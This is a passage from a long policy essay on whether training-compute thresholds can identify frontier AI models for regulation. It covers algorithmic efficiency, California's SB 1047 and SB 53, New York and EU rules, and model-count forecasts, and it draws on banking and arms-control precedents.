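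Distillation can also make a model more capable than its own training compute suggests. A laboratory can train one very large model, keep it private, and use its outputs to train smaller models for sale. Most of its released models could then be below 10^26 even though they all depended on a model above it. McCandlish's disclosure does not show how far this is true of Claude.

### Better algorithms and a fixed number

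Developers also keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing. If the need falls by the same factor each year, then:

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed now ÷ (yearly factor)^*t*

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, which is Epoch's central estimate, the capability will need about 2.8 × 10^24.

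Estimates of the yearly factor vary widely. A 2024 study by Epoch researchers found that the compute needed for a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months, or close to threefold a year. Its 95 percent interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or from about 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. In January 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold. Part of the disagreement arises because studies that measure only text prediction leave out improvements in reinforcement learning, which tests of finished models include.

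| Improvement each year | Compute needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Fourfold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

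The US government first used the 10^26 figure in October 2023, a little over three years before McCandlish's post. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations then takes about 3.3 × 10^24 now. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would therefore leave more capable models uncovered than the original threshold did when it was new. The proposed threshold would be stricter than the 2023 one was only if methods improved by less than about 2.1-fold a year.

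These figures describe developers that use the best current methods. Some of those methods are secret, and a company with older methods needs more compute for the same result. The same compute threshold can therefore allow one company a much stronger model than another.

### What a compute line can still do

McCandlish's disclosure is a serious problem for using compute to rank the leading models. It matters less for the filter Heim and Koessler proposed, which only has to separate models worth testing from the great majority that are not.

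If methods improve threefold a year, a company with half its rival's compute can make up the difference with methods about eight months ahead, but a company with a thousandth of the compute would need methods more than six years ahead. A firm that spends $100,000 on training gets about 9 × 10^22 operations at the earlier rental price, less than a hundredth of 10^25. It is very unlikely to match the leaders unless it distils one of their models or starts from a model someone else has trained.

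Compute therefore still separates a small group of developers from the thousands of companies that build on their models. The 50 to 100 models Scher and colleagues counted above 10^24 operations probably came from a few dozen developers at most, because many developers have made several. A lower compute threshold could bring the missing Claude models back under the rules while exempting nearly everyone else, especially if the law also had a revenue or spending test.

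How long the lower threshold of 10^25 operations would work depends on training totals that McCandlish did not give. If the Anthropic frontier model that used the least compute took 3 × 10^25 operations, an equally capable model could fall below the threshold in about a year if training efficiency improves threefold a year, or in about seven months if it improves sixfold. If that model took 9 × 10^25, those times would be about two years and 15 months. A legislature that doesn't know these totals could set a threshold that is out of date before the law takes effect.

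California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions could catch this problem early. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions so that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier. If McCandlish is right, the present definition misses some of them. The department must also consider whether developers can tell early that they are covered and whether outsiders can check. It stopped accepting public comments for the first review on June 1, 2026, six months before McCandlish's post, but it can still consider his figures because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

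### Proposals to count inference

If the compute total included inference, it would partly measure a model's popularity. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and produces a trillion tokens a day performs 2 × 10^23 operations daily. It would pass 10^26 operations after 500 days, even if it were mediocre. A much more dangerous model with a few hundred users would stay far below that threshold.

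A limit on the compute used for each task would track danger better, but the developer does not know in advance how much a customer will use. A customer could also split one large task into many small requests or spread it over several accounts. If the developer has published the model's parameters, people can run it on their own machines, where no provider counts the compute they use.

Ansari proposes regulating the services that run models as well as the training. He assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and rates 15 of them "currently deployable", which means only that commercial products already use the basic technology. The rating also assumes a cooperative provider and users of low to medium skill. None of the 20 would be adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. The ratings are one person's judgment, though a second rater scored seven of the mechanisms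 and agreed exactly on five.

Identity checks are harder to apply to inference than to training. A cloud company can ask a customer who books thousands of chips for three months how it plans to use them. A company that serves a model receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs, and inspecting each one would reveal what people are asking about. Ansari considers this a more serious privacy problem than monitoring training runs. He would keep training compute as an early filter and add rules for inference.

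Noam Brown, an AI researcher quoted in Zvi's *AI #172*, has a simpler proposal, which is for laboratories to test each model at several budgets and publish the scores together with the tokens, time or money used to get them. He also wants their safety policies to account for inference when they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level. In the hacking example, a tester would report a 2 percent success rate if the model had one attempt and up to 87 percent if it had 100. A regulator could require both figures for models above the compute threshold. This would cost far less than monitoring every user, but it would miss models below the threshold.

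California's November recommendations would count some inference differently. Developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. They would also report quarterly how they divide all their computing, according to Wiblin. The state could also cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists among the main proposals.

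Such reports would help with McCandlish's concern about how fast AI is accelerating research, which training totals cannot measure. A research agent does much of its work through inference, so the computing it uses would appear in the report even if none of it went into a new model. Companies could still relabel AI research as something else, as Wiblin warns, and the quarterly figures may not show how much computing went into any one model. None of these recommendations is law.

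### The figures that would settle it

To find out whether training compute still identifies the most capable models, a regulator would need audited compute totals for many models from several companies, and those models' scores on the same tests. The totals would have to use one counting method and list pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data separately. They should also cover unreleased models and any model that served as a teacher. The scores should come from outside testers who give every model the same inference budgets.

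The regulator could then compare possible thresholds. Suppose that 20 models are within a year of the best, and that 12 of them were trained with more than 10^26 operations and 19 with more than 10^25. The higher threshold would miss eight of the models that most need testing, and the lower one would miss one. The regulator would also have to count the weak models above each threshold, because a low enough threshold would cover all 20 but also far too many others. If several of the 20 had used less compute than hundreds of ordinary models, no compute threshold would work, and the law would need another way to choose which models to test.

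Much of this evidence already exists for one company. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's report on Anthropic, lists what the evaluators saw during their stay, including figures on training compute and test results for internal models. Anthropic said it redacted details because they could help other developers. Even with access, METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

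Competing laboratories have a reason to keep these totals private, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even his rough figure had a downside. An auditor could collect the totals confidentially and publish only how many of the most capable models fall on each side of 10^25 and 10^26. Those counts would be enough to choose between the two thresholds without revealing to any company how its rivals train.

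## Do covered groups shrink or grow over time?

A threshold that fits the leading developers when a law passes may not fit them two years later. Legislators can rewrite the rule, as California's did several times before passing SB 53, or companies can grow past a threshold that stays the same. In the United States, rewriting has so far mostly reduced the number of companies with heavy duties, while growth increases the number above any fixed threshold.

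A covered group shrinks fastest when the rule that defines it is repealed. When President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, every developer above its 10^26 threshold immediately lost its federal reporting duties. Kumar and Manning describe another federal rule from that month, the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have imposed requirements on models above 10^26 operations as part of export policy. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the framework, and neither this decision nor Trump's involved any argument about where the threshold should be.

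### How California narrowed its bill

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Legislators meant the cost test to reassure small companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for members of the Assembly, said that the $100 million floor "cannot be altered except by future legislative action." But a state agency could have changed the compute threshold every year from 2027. The printed bill, *SB 1047*, would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations.

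This arrangement made it much easier to remove developers from coverage than to add them. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $112 million. If the agency had lowered the compute line to 5 × 10^25, a model of that size would still have been exempt because it would have cost only $56 million. The agency could have raised the line without this problem.

The cost floor would also have released developers as computing got cheaper, without any decision by the agency. If prices fell by 30 percent a year, then:

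compute that $100 million buys after *t* years = 8.9 × 10^25 ÷ 0.7^*t*

After three years a developer could train a model with 2.6 × 10^26 operations for $100 million, and after five years one with 5.3 × 10^26. Neither model would be covered. The final text, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), raises the $100 million with inflation, so the exemption would have grown slightly faster than this.

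In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered too little as well as too much. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

SB 53 had no revenue test when it reached the Assembly committee in July 2025. Anyone who had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer" with the full set of duties. The committee's analysis for its July 16 hearing, *SB 53* (2025), records that Senator Wiener, the bill's author, agreed to exempt developers with revenue of $100 million or less, to protect small start-ups. Anthropic had proposed the same figure nine days earlier. By September the revenue threshold for full duties had risen to $500 million, but the bill also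 had a new tier with fewer duties for developers with less revenue.

The table shows what each version would have required of three hypothetical companies, each with one model trained using 1.2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $134 million.

| Version | $60 million in revenue | $200 million | $900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text, 2024 | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
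| SB 53, after the July 16 amendments | No duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| SB 53, as enacted | Basic duties | Basic duties | Full duties |

The September changes therefore reduced the number of companies with full duties but increased the number with at least some. The company with $60 million in revenue had no duties under the amended July text but must now publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. Accounts that mention only the rise from $100 million to $500 million omit these newly covered companies.

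The "full duties" and the penalties for violating them also became lighter. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, and the July version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030. The enacted law requires none. For the company in the table, the maximum penalty under SB 1047 would have been 10 percent of the cost of its training run, or about $13 million, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The maximum penalty was $10 million in the July version of SB 53 and is $1 million in the enacted law.

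### The models that California left out

Another change in September, which matters more now than it did then, removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. Under the July text, the threshold determined which companies were covered, but a covered company's duties also extended to its smaller general-purpose models. The company could leave a model out of its safety protocol only by explaining why the model posed no material catastrophic risk. The committee's second analysis, dated September 11 and also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

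McCandlish's disclosure shows what this removed. Anthropic very probably has at least one model above 10^26, so the July wording would have made it a large developer. It would then also have owed a transparency report for each new Claude model below that threshold, unless its protocol excluded the model and gave a reason. The July version was close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, because it identified a company by one model's compute and then regulated the company's other models too.

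The legislature also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. Under the July wording, a loss of control counted if it injured someone or damaged property, and theft of a model's parameters counted even if nobody was hurt. The enacted law requires death or bodily injury in both cases. The July wording might have covered the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, although a court would have had to decide whether breaking into a company's systems damages its property.

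Not all opponents wanted a smaller group. In a September letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size." They cited DeepSeek as a small company with influential and possibly risky models, and quoted the California report's warning against generic size tests. The objection has merit, but it is hard to tell whether the trade groups wanted small developers to have full duties or hoped the argument would weaken the bill. The letter also asked for lower penalties and more time to correct violations.

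The California Legislature recognized in the enacted *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that the covered group may prove too small. It found that models from smaller companies, or from developers behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." The bill's July text also included a finding that the 10^26 threshold covered only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars on models, but the enacted law does not.

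### What New York dropped and Illinois added

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The 2026 amendments replaced the test of $100 million in computing costs with California's two classes of developer. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

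The change of measure reduced some companies' duties and increased others'. A laboratory that has spent $150 million on training frontier models but earns only $60 million a year would have had full duties under the original bill and now has only basic ones. A developer that trains a model above 10^26 for $80 million, after chip prices have fallen, would have been exempt under the original bill. The amended act gives it basic duties, or full ones if its group earns more than $500 million. As computing gets cheaper, the amended act's lower tier will therefore grow, whereas the original bill would have exempted more new developers.

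Since then, states have mostly added duties without changing which developers they cover. New York set a shorter deadline for incident reports than California did and added a registration requirement. Illinois added yearly audits starting in 2028, two years before the audits that California had planned and then dropped.

Some federal proposals would cover more developers. For example, Anthropic's framework sets a lower compute threshold and the FRONTIER Act sets a lower revenue threshold, but neither is law.

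This history is weak evidence that covered groups generally shrink. Sponsors often give up provisions to get a bill passed, so a comparison of drafts will usually show some narrowing. New York and Illinois also copied much of California's law, so the three states are not fully independent cases. None of them has yet raised its thresholds after companies began to comply.

### A fixed line in a growing industry

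If a compute threshold stays fixed, more models will cross it. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would exceed each of several thresholds by the end of 2028. They started with the total compute used for AI and estimated that it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from a detailed forecast of chip supply, and 6.3-fold, the annual growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, a choice they acknowledge was subjective.

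They assumed that 40 percent of the computing would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of models above each threshold at the end of each year, with the range that contained 90 percent of the runs.

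| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The median number of models above 10^25 grows by more each year, rising by 22 in 2025 and by 48 in 2028. By 2028, about 27 models would also exceed 10^27, the level at which Miotti and Aguirre would ban training. But the percentage growth slows, from nearly 100 percent in 2025 to about 41 percent in 2028.

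Under a relative line that covers models within a factor of ten of the largest one, the same forecast has a steady median of 14 to 16 newly covered models a year. The totals in the table include old models, so they aren't directly comparable with this figure. For 2028, the forecast is about 15 newly covered models under the relative line, 34 under a fixed line of 10^26 and 48 under Europe's fixed line of 10^25. A regulator that mainly examines new releases would therefore have about a third as much work under the relative line as under Europe's. The forecast for the relative line is also uncertain, with a range of 7 to 35 for 2028.

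### How the forecast has held up

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90 percent ranges. This was an easy test, because they had used data from those same years to choose several of the method's settings. The test on 2024 was somewhat more independent. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's database had 24, though they had already set the size of that year's largest model to match the data.

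The pace in early 2025 also fits the median forecast of about 45 models by December. Epoch had counted 30 models above 10^25 by mid-April, six more than at the end of 2024, and at that rate the total would have reached about 45 by December. This projection rests on only three and a half months of data, and a cluster of spring releases could have made the pace look faster than it was.

The forecast for 10^26 is more doubtful. Kumar and Manning counted two released models above that line in April 2025 and expected about 24 by the end of 2026. If McCandlish is right, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, and OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. So leading developers have released strong new models without the growth in training runs that the forecast assumes. The total could still fall within the range of 12 to 38, because other companies may have crossed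 the line and some of Anthropic's models may be above it. An actual count would require training compute totals, which most developers keep private.

Epoch's database includes only models that meet some test of importance, such as wide use or a training cost above $1 million, so the forecast's medians are more likely to be too low than too high. Kumar and Manning also left out modified versions of existing models, which EU law can treat as new ones. But the forecast includes models released only in China and some image and video generators, which the EU's rules may not cover.

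The number of covered models can grow without many more companies being covered. Five developers that each released four models a year above 10^26 would add 20 models annually without bringing any new company under SB 53. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scale, but they forecast only the number of models. Their results support the worry that Europe's AI Office will have too many models to examine. They give much less support to David Sacks's claim that American rules will reach ordinary companies, because the heavier American duties also depend on revenue or spending.

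SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold will also slowly cover more companies, because the law does not adjust it for inflation. At 3 percent annual inflation, $500 million will be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years. This effect is small compared with the growth of AI companies, whose revenue can double in a year.

### Who may move the line

Whether these changes continue unchecked depends on who can revise the thresholds. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments facing more covered models could hire more staff, lighten the duties for less risky models or exclude some models altogether. The laws and bills differ greatly in how easily officials could exclude models or add developers that the thresholds miss.

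| Rule | Who can change its scope | In which direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Both |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, for compute only | Both on paper, but the cost floor would have blocked most widening |
| SB 53, July 2025 | The Attorney General | Both, but only among well-resourced developers at the frontier |
| SB 53, as enacted | The legislature, after yearly advice | Both |
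| FRONTIER Act (pending) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Upwards only |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Secretary proposes and Congress approves | Both |

The EU has the most flexible arrangement. Article 51 of the AI Act directs the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. It does so through delegated acts, which are regulations that fill in or update a law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, normally have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold, so it can cover one dangerous system without lowering the threshold for everyone. It could also raise the threshold to 10^26, as the Joint Research Centre study recommended, without a new vote on the Act unless Parliament or the Council objected. In late 2026 the threshold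 was still 10^25.

The July version of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation every year, and even replace the compute threshold with a capability or financial test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that if the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, could cause a catastrophe, he would have to report this to the legislature and could not cover them himself. The September amendments replaced his power to change the definition with a process that was only advisory.

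Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology only makes recommendations, with the first due by January 1, 2027. It must follow any federal definition as far as that fits SB 53's purposes. Congress could therefore influence the recommendations without overriding California's law. If a federal statute used a threshold of 10^25, for example, the department would have a reason to propose the same figure.

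The legislature does not have to act on the report. If it passes an ordinary bill in 2027, the new definition will take effect on January 1, 2028. By then, a developer whose methods become three times as efficient each year will need a third of the compute it needed for the same capability when the department made its recommendation. A delegated act that nobody opposed could take effect months earlier, though the Commission would also need time to draft it and consult experts.

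The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make the definition even harder to change. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if both houses of Congress approved it by joint resolution, which normally also needs the president's signature. This requirement would stop companies from getting the threshold raised by persuading a single official, but it would also keep the Secretary from quickly covering a dangerous model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations.

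The FRONTIER Act makes it easiest to narrow the covered group, because an official can raise its thresholds but only Congress can lower them. Its sponsors may have wanted to protect small firms from a future regulator, as SB 1047's sponsors did in California with its $100 million floor. But that protection is harder to defend because the thresholds may also cover too few companies.

Laws that need a new vote for every change make it harder to narrow coverage quietly, but they can also keep covering outdated models while missing more capable new ones. Under SB 53, an old model trained with more than 10^26 operations still counts as a frontier model after much better ones appear, while a new model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations does not count even if it is the most capable available. Congress or a state legislature could reduce this problem by letting an agency lower a threshold temporarily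 and requiring a vote to make the change permanent. The emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty works similarly.

### The banking precedent

Legislators can shrink a covered group by raising the threshold, as Congress did with American banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter supervision of bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, although adjusting the original figure for inflation would have raised it to only about $58 billion. Congress let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, but in 2019 the Fed chose fairly light rules for most of them.

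Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), had asked a Senate committee in 2015 to raise the $50 billion line, arguing that banks like his did not pose the same risks as the largest ones. The assets of SVB's parent company grew from about $57 billion at the end of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day, when its parent was still below the $250 billion line.

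That April, the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It blamed the bank's managers and board first, for failing to manage basic risks. It also found that the Fed's supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was or acted forcefully enough on the problems they found. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

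The review concluded that the looser rules after 2018 and a shift towards less assertive supervision had made the Fed less effective. It estimated that under the earlier liquidity rule SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022. The bank would then have had to hold more of them or change its funding. The review said stricter rules would probably have made the bank more resilient, but it did not claim they would have prevented the failure.

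Critics dispute the review's finding about the rules. Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Fed when it wrote the 2019 rules, denied that they had contributed to the collapse. Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, objected that a single board member had overseen the review and called for an independent one. Others noted that the Fed's stress tests at the time were based on a recession with low interest rates, so SVB might well have passed them. Even the full liquidity rule was not based on a scenario in which a bank loses about a quarter of its deposits in a day.

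The critics have a good case that the higher threshold alone did not cause the failure, since examiners already had access to the bank and knew about many of its weaknesses. But the government's response counts against the judgment that banks of this size needed lighter rules. Although SVB was below the threshold, officials treated its failure as a danger to the whole financial system. Two days after closing the bank, they invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect all of its depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit.

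The SVB case is weaker evidence about AI than about banks. A bank's assets contribute to the danger of its failure, and the bank reports them to regulators every quarter. Training compute is a rougher sign of danger, and outsiders often cannot check it. SVB also kept more oversight after its relief than an AI developer would. A bank below $250 billion still had examiners, capital requirements and deposit insurance, whereas a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53. If legislators raise an AI threshold too far, the developers they release may have no regulator watching them.

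In both banking and AI, rules can take effect late for companies that grow fast. SVB's parent had more than $100 billion in assets by the end of 2020. But the Fed's rules use a four-quarter average, which did not pass that line until 2021, and after transition periods SVB would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024. SB 53 can cause a similar delay because it uses the previous year's revenue. A laboratory that earned $200 million in 2026 and earns $3 billion in 2027 will not need a safety framework until January 2028, even if it released its most dangerous model in spring 2027.

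## What arms control shows about limits on a chosen set of rivals

Congress could change which American banks a rule covered because it has authority over all of them. No legislature has authority over rival governments, so when they limit their weapons they also have to agree on whom the limits cover, and any of them can refuse to join or later leave the agreement. The table shows how four attempts dealt with this. In the last, on computers, the United States decided largely by itself which countries could buy fast machines, so it was not an agreement between rivals.

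| Limit | Who was covered | How they were chosen | The line | How it changed or ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | The strongest navies left after the First World War | Total battleship tonnage; 10,000 tons for most other warships | Japan's notice ended it for everyone at the end of 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Almost every state, in two classes | Whether a state had tested a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 | Having a nuclear explosive | Members made it permanent in 1995 |
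| INF Treaty, 1987, and New START, 2010 | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | The two largest nuclear arsenals | Missile range; number of deployed warheads | The US left the first in 2019; the second expired in 2026 |
| US computer export controls, 1990s and 2000s | Buyers abroad, in country tiers | The US government's view of each country | Computing speed | The government kept raising the line, then replaced the measure |

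### Five navies and a ratio

The United States invited the other main naval powers to a conference in Washington in November 1921 to stop a race in battleships. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, counts only five great powers by then, because Germany and Austria-Hungary had lost the First World War and Russia was in civil war. According to a U.S. Navy history, the organisers left Germany out because they believed the Treaty of Versailles had already settled its disarmament.

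The treaty mainly limited "capital ships", the battleships and battlecruisers at the centre of each fleet. The official text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), allows 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. Many accounts give 1.75 for France and Italy, but that would have allowed them 183,750 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so the totals allowed 15 American, 15 British and nine Japanese ships of the largest size.

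The ratio came from an American plan, which *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* calls the "stop now" proposal, to stop building roughly where the three biggest fleets stood. Stopping there meant giving up many ships. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), by the arms control specialist Michael Krepon, puts the capital ships given up at 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan, counting ships still under construction.

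Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of American strength. Tokyo accepted 60 percent only as part of a bargain in which the three Pacific powers agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, so an American fleet crossing the ocean would have had no strong bases near Japan.

The negotiators also had to agree on how to measure a ship's tonnage. "Standard displacement" included the ship's crew, ammunition and stores but not its fuel, which suited navies that had to cross oceans. Like thresholds for training compute, the treaty's limits meant little until everyone counted the same way.

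### Building up to the line

The treaty counted any warship other than an aircraft carrier as a capital ship if it was above 10,000 tons or had guns wider than 8 inches. It set no limit on how many ships below those thresholds a navy could have. France stated when it ratified the treaty that the ratios could not be extended to other kinds of ship.

Navies soon designed cruisers right up to the treaty's limits. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) argued that the conference had created the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns, a type "no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although experience in the European war had given no reason to build it. By 1930 Japan had 12 such ships built or on the way, and the United States had a programme for 23. Krepon concludes that the treaty redirected the competition into cruisers and submarines, and calls its ten-year break from battleship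 building "a fiction".

That goes too far, since Dingman finds that governments scrapped battleships as the treaty required and cut their naval budgets. France, Italy and several smaller powers were also building fast light cruisers before the treaty, so some of the cruiser race would have happened anyway. But the treaty's limit probably explains the size of the new ships, since three navies with different needs are unlikely to have all chosen 10,000 tons by chance.

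Limiting cruisers took eight years. A conference at Geneva failed in 1927 when Britain and the United States quarrelled over cruiser sizes and numbers. In London in 1930, the three largest naval powers agreed on totals for smaller warships too. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the heavy-cruiser limits as 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan. Japan's limit was again 60 percent of the American one. To make this easier for Japan to accept, the United States agreed to finish its last ships late, so that Japan would have 72 percent of American heavy-cruiser strength in 1935 and its share would fall only after that.

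### Japan leaves

The compromise split Japan. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi argued that Japan could not win an arms race, and he needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he eventually died of the wound. Officers who opposed the treaties then pushed treaty supporters out of influential posts.

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito wrote that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system itself. Japan proposed a "common upper limit", the same maximum for every navy, set as low as possible. Britain and the United States refused, and Japan's delegates walked out of the next London conference on January 15, 1936.

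Japan resented its lower rank, and the unequal ratio gave the treaty's opponents a simple complaint. But The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Japan gained a lot from the limits, and that its navy's leaders wanted an arms race anyway. Dingman also blames American and British leaders, who had treated the earlier conferences as important to their own careers but by 1936 no longer thought the limits essential to their countries' security. An equal ratio might have kept Japan in the treaty longer, but it would also have given Japan command of the western Pacific, because the other two navies had other oceans to patrol.

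Any party could end the Washington treaty for all five by giving two years' notice. Because of this weakness, Japan's decision to withdraw ended the treaty for the other four as well.

### A clause for outsiders

Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in March 1936 without Japan or Italy. It dropped the ratios and limited only the size of each type of ship. The signatories could build as many battleships as they liked, but none above 35,000 tons.

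They also planned for countries that stayed outside. Battleship guns could be no wider than 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept this by April 1937. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* records that Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had agreed to 14 inches, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and that Britain planned to ask Japan whether it wanted to be the only country to refuse. Japan did not accept, and its refusal alone raised the limit to 16 inches for everyone.

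The main safeguard was Article 25 of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps), one of several "escalator" clauses in the naval treaties. If an outside power authorised, built or bought a ship above the limits, a party could depart from them, but only as far as its security required. It had to tell the other parties exactly what it planned and why, then consult them for three months to keep the change as small as possible.

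By early 1938 the three governments suspected, but could not prove, that Japan was building larger battleships. On March 8 the US secretary of state told his embassy in London that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a violation by a country outside the treaty (Hull 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). He relied instead on Japan's refusal to say what it was building. France could not establish the facts either. Japanese naval circles replied that a weaker navy needs secrecy and warned that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the others did, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*.

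On June 30 the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower figure and would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard, 1938). The suspicion was correct, as Japan had laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, a ship of about 64,000 tons, almost twice the old limit.

Article 25 worked better than the Washington treaty's exit clause in one respect, because the parties moved to a new common limit and stayed in the treaty. But the ship they were responding to was already under construction when they began to consult, and the new limit was far too low to match it.

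### Two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The five countries that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

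A date is the clearest way to define a group, because nobody can argue about who is in it, but it takes no account of what happens later. India tested a device in 1974 and openly tested weapons in 1998, but it could join the Non-Proliferation Treaty only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. An amendment would need a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board, so any of the five can block a change to the group.

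The other members accepted this in exchange for two promises. They would have access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five would negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and all five still have nuclear weapons more than half a century later.

India has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It objects that the treaty permanently divides the world into countries that may have the bomb and countries that may not. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid". That is accurate as a description, since the treaty treats states differently depending on whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The usual defence is that any other rule would have been worse. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are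 nine. The treaty is not the only reason, because American security guarantees also persuaded several allies that they did not need their own weapons.

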